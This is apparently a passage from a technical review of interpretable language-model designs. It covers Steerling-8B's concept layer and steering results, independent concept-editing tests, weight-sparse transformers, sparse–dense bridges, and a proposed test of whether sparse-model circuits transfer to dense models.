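More training didn't always improve alignment or keep the named and unnamed parts separate. During Steerling-8B's pretraining, alignment peaked at nearly 4 in the first third and then declined, while the overlap between the parts rose sharply in the last third. Madsen and colleagues link that rise to changes in the training schedule. Mid-training reduced the overlap to 1.55, but instruction tuning raised it to 2.86.

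### How much passes through named concepts?

The concept contribution of 0.876 sounds like an answer, but it counts the named and unnamed parts together. If *s* stands for what each part adds to a token's score, the measure is

$$\frac{|s_{\text{named}}| + |s_{\text{unnamed}}|}{|s_{\text{named}}| + |s_{\text{unnamed}}| + |s_{\text{residual}}|}$$

If the named concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, the unnamed features 7 and the residual 1, the measure is 0.89, although the named concepts supply only a ninth of the score. Because the measure uses absolute values, it can also be high when contributions cancel. If the named part contributes 5, the unnamed part −5 and the residual 1, the measure is 0.91, but the total score is 1, all of it from the residual.

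None of the four measures gives the named concepts' share separately. The unnamed part's share could easily be large, because it has three times as many features and is trained, like a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct its target, which here is whatever the named concepts leave out. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* therefore overstates what the design does when it says the layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

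People can interpret some of the unnamed features after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes features that respond to British spelling, typing errors, and words for "you" in six languages. These examples don't show what share of the unnamed features people could understand.

An incomplete list of concepts is less of a problem for a narrow task. Sun and colleagues (2025) had earlier built concept bottleneck language models, using ChatGPT to propose concepts for particular datasets. According to Madsen and colleagues, the concepts for one collection of news articles covered categories such as sport, business and technology. A short list like this can supply most of the information needed to sort articles by topic. A general language model also has to predict commas, word endings and the next digit in a sum, and if its list is mostly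 topics, much of the information for those predictions will have to come through other channels.

Even if named concepts accounted for a large share of a word's score, they would explain only the last step. Suppose the model predicts "penalty" because its lower layers copied the word from an earlier sentence. The resulting state may also activate the football concept, whose direction raises the score for "penalty". The split would then correctly credit football with part of the score, but it wouldn't show the copying that led to the prediction. A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, raises a similar worry, that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts driving its decisions. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

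### Steering

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether changing a concept changes the output. They added the concept's direction, at a chosen strength γ, to the hidden states from some layer *L* onwards:

$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \gamma\, \frac{K_c}{\|K_c\|}, \qquad l \ge L$$

They tried this with 72 random concepts. A language model rated each resulting text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and on how well it read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is high only if both are high.

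| Condition | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The directions clearly affect what the model writes. Steering with them expressed the concept more strongly than simple prompting did, but it produced worse text, and both steered versions in the table had a lower combined score than prompting.

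Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues therefore added short training phases that injected a concept's direction and rewarded the model for activating the concept and choosing words typical of it. In a smaller comparison, these phases raised the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, so most of steering's effect on content did not depend on them. Quality improved more, from 0.99 to 1.14, and the combined score rose from 1.09 to 1.19, just above the 1.16 that the pretrained model reached with a prompt.

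This is good evidence that people can influence the model through its concept directions, but weaker evidence that the model relies on the same concepts when no one intervenes. The injected direction passes through several layers and also adds directly to the scores of matching tokens, so it can change the text even if the concept's usual activation has little effect. Researchers can also steer ordinary language models with directions they find after training. Showing that the concept layer helps would require comparing the two methods on models that differ only in that layer.

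### An independent test

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether people outside the company could correct Steerling-8B's mistakes. They gave the model descriptions of 400 patients, 144 of whom faced a serious hazard, and checked whether it recommended urgent action. They then overwrote the activations of the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. The results below are for the 132 hazards that a doctor wrote as test cases.

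| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Related concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Related concepts set to high values from successful cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Editing relevant concepts did no better than editing random ones. Basu and colleagues conclude that the concept layer contributes very little to the model's output. They point out that 99.92 per cent of its activations were below 0.01.

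However, one would expect that figure from the design. Steerling-8B uses at most 32 named concepts for each token, and the figure corresponds to about 27 active concepts out of 33,732. A few active concepts could still have a large effect.

The task was also a poor test. Before any edit, Steerling-8B flagged 35 per cent of the hazardous cases and 30 per cent of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart. If a model flags about a third of cases roughly at random, running it again will correct about a third of its misses and lose about two thirds of its detections. The random edits had almost exactly this effect. Basu and colleagues also sampled the original answers at random, and mention switching to repeatable answers only for some tests of another model.

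So the experiment doesn't support the idea that users can fix Steerling-8B's errors by editing concepts, but it also doesn't show that the concepts have no effect on its answers. A fairer test would use a task the model does well and check whether changing a relevant concept alters the answer more than changing an irrelevant one by the same amount. Repeating the test with the injection method the model was trained to respond to would also help.

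### Comparing costs

The costs of different methods vary widely, and so do the ways in which researchers measured them:

| Method | Reported cost | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck for birds (Koh and colleagues) | 2.4 percentage points more errors | Joint bottleneck and standard network on the same photographs |
| RECAP heads for 64 words (Dingeto) | 0.010 nats, possibly zero | Language loss of a small model and its control |
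| Codebooks on attention heads (Tamkin and colleagues) | 4.3 percentage points fewer correct tokens | Models with and without codes on Wikipedia |
| Weight-sparse transformers (OpenAI) | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Sparse and dense models of similar ability |
| Prover-verifier game (Kirchner and colleagues) | About half the gain in accuracy | Training for checkable solutions and for correct answers alone |
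| Steerling-8B (Madsen and colleagues) | About 11 per cent lower average score | Seven benchmarks, against models with other data and more compute |
| Steerling's concept layer without a residual (Madsen and colleagues) | About 5 percentage points on HellaSwag | Smaller models with and without the residual |

These figures can't be ranked directly. A scaling law can convert a rise in loss, such as Steerling's 0.11 nats, into an equivalent amount of extra compute, but there is no similar conversion for errors on bird photographs or gains in maths. The baselines also differ. Dingeto's control received the same training without the heads, Steerling's competitors differ from it in many ways, and the test that removes the residual compares two concept models.

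The methods also produce different results. RECAP takes little extra compute, but it makes only 64 facts readable in one layer, and the model may not use them. Training with sparse weights takes much more compute and produces small circuits that can perform a task, though not always in the way the full model does. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would have to train the same model on the same data with each one, choose a readability test that applies to all of them, and measure how much extra compute each needs to pass it without losing ability.

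## Do the findings hold for models trained without the objective?

The extra compute needed to train a readable model would matter less if findings from it also applied to ordinary models. OpenAI's researchers don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency. In a summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao describes the main aim as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, which could help people develop a general theory of cognition. Such a model would help explain frontier models only if they work in similar ways to it. The researchers consider it plausible that sparse and dense models learn the same kinds of circuits, but they present only preliminary evidence.

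### Three different claims

One circuit in the study tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. When the program first assigns a set to the variable, an attention head in layer 4 copies the variable's name onto the token for the set. When the variable appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that token and copies the type from it.

The weakest claim about transfer is that training another sparse model on different data should also produce small circuits. The replication on simple stories in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* mostly supports this claim, but it doesn't show that ordinary models contain the same circuits.

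A stronger claim is that ordinary models have the same features. In this example, a dense model would also store the variable's name at the token for the set. To show this, researchers would need to train a dense model independently, read the name from that token with a new probe, and check that the model uses it. The claim may be false, because the objective may have created the feature. RECAP made its chosen words readable in Pythia but did not make other words more readable, so its readable words are weak evidence of what an ordinary model stores in that layer.

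The strongest claim is that ordinary, dense models run the same algorithm. A dense model would have to label the token with the name, use the name to find the token later, and then copy the type. To support this claim, researchers would need to edit each step in a dense model and see the effects the algorithm predicts, including on programs unlike those in the training data.

### An attack worked out from a sparse model

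The most direct test of transfer so far comes from the circuit that counts nested brackets. The model has to end a flat list with one closing bracket and a nested list with two. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers reduced the circuit to 7 nodes and 4 edges, which work in three steps:

1. The embedding of an open bracket marks that token.
2. An attention head in layer 2 attends about equally to every token so far, so its output is the average of the marks.
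3. A head in layer 4 compares this average with a threshold and signals "nested" only if the average is higher.

If *b*ₜ is 1 at an open bracket and 0 at any other token, the average after *n* tokens is

$$d_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} b_t$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.07. A flat list with one open bracket among 20 tokens gives 0.05, and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so the model closes both correctly. But a nested list with two open brackets among 40 tokens also gives 0.05, so the model closes it as if it were flat.

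The researchers also used this account to predict that an unmatched open bracket in a comment would make the sparse model treat a flat list as nested, and it did. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

This is good evidence that the models share a weakness, but dense models might have it for another reason, such as long nested lists being rare in training. The researchers report the transfer only for long lists. The averaging explanation would be more convincing if the misleading comment fooled dense models too, because length couldn't account for that error.

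The researchers also compared the models' losses on individual tokens. Largely the same tokens were hard for sparse and dense models, and their losses correlated about as strongly as those of dense models with different random starts. This is weak evidence about mechanisms, because some tokens, such as the name a programmer gives a new variable, are hard for any model to predict reliably. A more informative comparison would first subtract each token's average loss across many models, then check whether sparse and dense models still had unusually high losses on the same tokens.

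### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

To explain a particular dense model, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model to match it and linked the two with bridges. Each bridge has an encoder *f*ᵢ, which maps the dense state *h*ᵢᵈ to an estimate of the sparse state *h*ᵢˢ, and a decoder *g*ᵢ, which does the reverse. Each model had four layers, with a bridge before every attention block and every feedforward block.

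Besides the ordinary language loss, training used three bridge losses. The first rewards accurate translation in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\, h_i^s\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\, h_i^d\big)$$

NMSE is a normalised squared error. A translation can have a small squared error and still lose a detail that later layers need, so the other two losses test whether those layers can use the translated state. Write *S*ᵢ and *D*ᵢ for the parts of the sparse and dense models from block *i* onwards, and *y*ᵈ for the dense model's own prediction. Then

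$$\mathcal{L}_{d \to s} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^d,\, S_i(f_i(h_i^d))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{s \to d} = \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^d,\, D_i(g_i(h_i^s))\big)$$

Each term penalises any difference between the dense model's own prediction and the one produced by starting the computation in one model, crossing a bridge and finishing in the other. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense blocks, but eight blocks already allow 256 mixtures, so the researchers used only those that switch models once.

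They then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. In the sparse circuit for closing strings, they chose a channel that seemed to encode the type of quotation mark. If its activation is *a* for a double mark and *a*′ for a single one, the edit to the dense state is

$$\Delta h^d = s\,(a' - a)\,r$$

where *r* is the channel's direction in the dense model, taken from the bridge and rescaled, and *s* is a strength between 0 and 1. When a string had opened with a double mark, this edit steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing it with a single one.

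The result was weaker on a second task, in which the model had to put a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". The researchers edited a channel that was strongly negative on lines beginning with words such as "if" and "while". This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the increase was less steep than for quotation marks.

These edits show that the dense model has directions that influence both choices and that the bridges can locate them, but not that a sparse model trained on its own would have developed matching features. The bridge losses directly reward the sparse model for having states that translate into the dense model's states, so some of the agreement comes from the training. A useful baseline would find the quote direction without the sparse model, by subtracting the dense model's average state for one type of quotation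 mark from its average for the other. If that edit worked equally well, the sparse model would have added little to the search.

The matching helps someone who wants to explain only this dense model. The two models have to agree at eight places, which leaves less room for them to use different algorithms than if they only had to agree on the final output. But the edits tested only one hand-picked channel in each of two tasks.

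### Comparing the circuits themselves

Sheng and Fu looked for parts that constrained and ordinary models share. They listed the ten highest-scoring groups of connections in each model's circuits for formal proofs, then measured overlap as the number of groups on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share five groups have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. The results below are for proofs that the models solved.

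| Models compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Two dense models with different random starts | 0.363 |
| Two 75% sparse models with different random starts | 0.549 |
| Dense and 25% sparse | 0.287 |
| Dense and 50% sparse | 0.326 |
| Dense and 75% sparse | 0.163 |
| Dense and 90% sparse | 0.167 |

A model with half its weights at zero resembled the dense model almost as much as another dense model did. At 75 per cent sparsity, the overlap was close to the 0.155 that Sheng and Fu expected by chance. However, each dense–sparse row compares only one pair of models, and no model in the table is nearly as sparse as OpenAI's sparsest, which have 99.9 per cent of their weights at zero.

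Two models can carry out the same algorithm with different parts, so low overlap doesn't prove that their algorithms differ. In one example that Sheng and Fu examined closely, the dense and sparse models used different components to carry out the same broad steps. In both models, attention selected information from earlier in the proof and copied it forward, and later neurons raised the scores of the right words.

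One might expect more agreement when the constrained model starts as a copy of the ordinary one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, tested this with GPT-2. They gave every attention link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed, and trained the model to open as few gates as possible without letting its language loss exceed a limit τ:

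$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} \le \tau$$

Here |*A*<sub>l</sub>| is the number of open gates in layer *l*. The model ended up using 0.22 per cent of its attention links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 nats.

On two standard tasks, about 40 to 50 per cent of the most important attention heads were the same in the original and sparse models. The links within corresponding heads overlapped by only 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they wanted to reorganise the computation rather than preserve it. But the sparse model's attention patterns are a poor guide to the original's. For example, many heads in ordinary GPT-2 direct much of their attention to the first token, even in late layers. In the sparse version, this attention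 was close to zero from layer 5 onwards.

Some of these differences may have come from the extra training rather than the sparsity. Draye and colleagues compared the sparse model with the original GPT-2, not with a copy trained for as long without the gates.

### Agreement on familiar inputs can mislead

A simpler model that matches an ordinary one on familiar inputs may not match it on new kinds of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to complete strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the attention in the second layer and compared each simplified model with its original.

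One simplified version of the model kept only the four directions in which the attention queries and keys varied most. It made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Someone relying on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

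Another simplification caused the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues made each token attend only to its best match. The simplified model agreed with the original on new patterns, but it did slightly better when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where the original got only about 75 per cent right.

A similar problem appeared in models trained on Java code. Simplifying an attention head that copied earlier words left 75 per cent of the predictions for repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61 per cent in other programming languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. There was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting.

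These simplified models approximate existing models, so matching the originals should have been easier for them than for networks trained separately with a decodability objective. They still diverged, so it is risky to assume that a sparse model and a dense model with the same loss will behave alike on unfamiliar inputs.

A possible cause is that features needed for unusual inputs often vary little on ordinary inputs, so a method that keeps the largest variations drops them. The matching loss for bridges could have the same weakness, because a squared error gives large variations the most weight. The two KL losses would correct this only for features that affect predictions on the training text.

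### Sparse structure in ordinary models

Ordinary models may already have some of the structure that sparse training is meant to create. Arora and colleagues looked for it in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. They estimated how much each feedforward neuron affected the choice, then fixed all but the most important neurons at their average activations.

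Let *m* be the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. For a circuit *C* in a model *M*, they measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ means that every neuron is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full gap. They also calculated the score with the circuit's neurons held at their averages and all the others working, which should give 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters. About 200 neurons were enough to come close to both ideals.

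Earlier studies made neurons look less promising because they measured a feedforward block's output, which mixes the neurons together. In Arora and colleagues' first comparison, circuits built from these outputs were about 100 times as large as circuits built from the neurons. A better way of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

Some of the neurons also had understandable roles. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the search found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. An earlier study had found the same six categories in a different model,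 using cross-layer transcoders.

These circuits have few neurons but many connections. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to recover over 80 per cent of the behaviour on the verb task. The sparse model's string-closing circuit has nine connections. The tasks and the definitions of a connection differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but weight sparsity is meant to remove this kind of complexity. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

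Researchers disagree about how much structure ordinary models contain. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) reports that neurons in these models depend on neurons in other layers in a sparse, structured way. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the premise that dense models don't naturally provide interpretable units for circuits. Both could be partly right, since a few neurons can control one task even if most are hard to understand.

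### Shared features, different algorithms

Separately trained models can also have many features in common. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between smaller and larger models from the same family:

$$h_{\text{large}} \approx h_{\text{small}}P + b$$

To test a map, they ran the lower layers of GPT-2 small, used the map to translate the result, and finished the computation in the upper layers of GPT-2 medium. The combined model had a loss of 3.08 nats, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The medium model's upper layers could therefore use the translated states, but they couldn't make up for what the small model's lower layers had not computed. The match was worse for Google's Gemma 2 models, where the combined loss was 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the small model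 and 2.36 for the large one.

Probes trained on a small Pythia model worked on a larger one after a map translated the larger model's states. Directions that made one Gemma model answer in a given language worked in a second Gemma model for some languages but poorly for others. These results suggest that Dingeto's probes, which failed on a model with a different random start, might have worked with such a map.

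However, all of these models were trained without a decodability objective. To test whether the objective preserves the usual features, researchers could fit one map between a model trained with it and a control, and another between two controls. If the first map worked much worse, the objective would have changed more than the coordinates.

Even a perfect map between two models' features wouldn't show that the models use those features the same way. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that switches off a later attention head. The translated feature did the same in GPT-2 medium, but it also activated attention there, which they couldn't explain.

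Golechha and colleagues inferred that their modular network had learned the same algorithm for modular addition as ordinary networks, because the embeddings were similar. But as Friedman and colleagues point out, later studies found that small networks learn several quite different algorithms for this task.

Two methods can start from embeddings that place the numbers around exactly the same circle. Suppose that the numbers *a* and *b* are hours on a 12-hour clock, at angles θ<sub>a</sub> and θ<sub>b</sub>. One method multiplies their coordinates to find the point for the sum:

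$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The other method adds the two points as arrows from the centre. The combined arrow points halfway between the two hours, and doubling its angle gives the answer. For 1 and 3, the arrow points to 2, and doubling gives 4. The arrow's length is

$$2\left|\cos\frac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right|$$

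so it shrinks to nothing when the hours are opposite each other. For 1 and 7, the two arrows cancel, and the second method has no answer, while the first still gives 8. (A network can reduce this problem by using several circles.) A probe would find the same features in both networks. Only the later steps, or the pattern of errors, would show that the algorithms differ.

### Designing a decisive test

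The long-list attack tested separately trained dense models but didn't edit their internal states. The bridge experiments did edit a dense model's states, but the sparse model had been trained to match it. A decisive test would train the two models independently and then edit the dense model's states.

It could use the bracket-counting circuit. Researchers would train several sparse and several dense models on the same code, to the same loss, without bridges. They would first check that the circuit describes the whole sparse model, because Drori found circuits that don't. Then, before examining the dense models, they would write down what the circuit predicts:

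- The internal signal for nesting depth should halve when the text becomes twice as long and contains no more open brackets.
- An unmatched open bracket in a comment should raise the signal as much as one in the list.
- Erasing the mark at any one open bracket should lower the signal by the same amount, wherever the bracket is, because the circuit weights all tokens equally.

A model that keeps a running count of unclosed brackets would also react to the comment, but its signal wouldn't shrink as the text gets longer. The first prediction can therefore distinguish the two algorithms.

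To find the depth signal in the dense models, the researchers would fit new probes on lists of normal length. They shouldn't choose a direction because editing it produces the predicted effect, since a flexible enough search can find a circuit even for a nonsense task. They would then take long nested lists that a dense model closes wrongly and raise the signal to the level it has on a short nested list. If the account is right, the model should write two closing brackets. Edits of the same size in random directions shouldn't have this effect.

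The tests should also include unfamiliar inputs, such as other kinds of brackets or another programming language. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong explanation is most likely to fail on these inputs.

The results also need a realistic ceiling, because dense models with different random starts may not share an algorithm with one another. Researchers could derive predictions from one dense model in the same way and test them on another. If *A* is the share of predictions that come true, a transfer score would be

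$$T = \frac{A_{\text{sparse} \to \text{dense}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{dense} \to \text{dense}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

If 80 per cent of the sparse model's predictions came true, compared with 90 per cent of the dense model's and 50 per cent by chance, *T* would be 0.75. A score near 1 would mean that predictions from the sparse model hold for a dense model about as often as predictions from another dense model do. If predictions from one dense model to another did little better than chance, the score would be uninformative, and researchers would have to explain each dense model separately.
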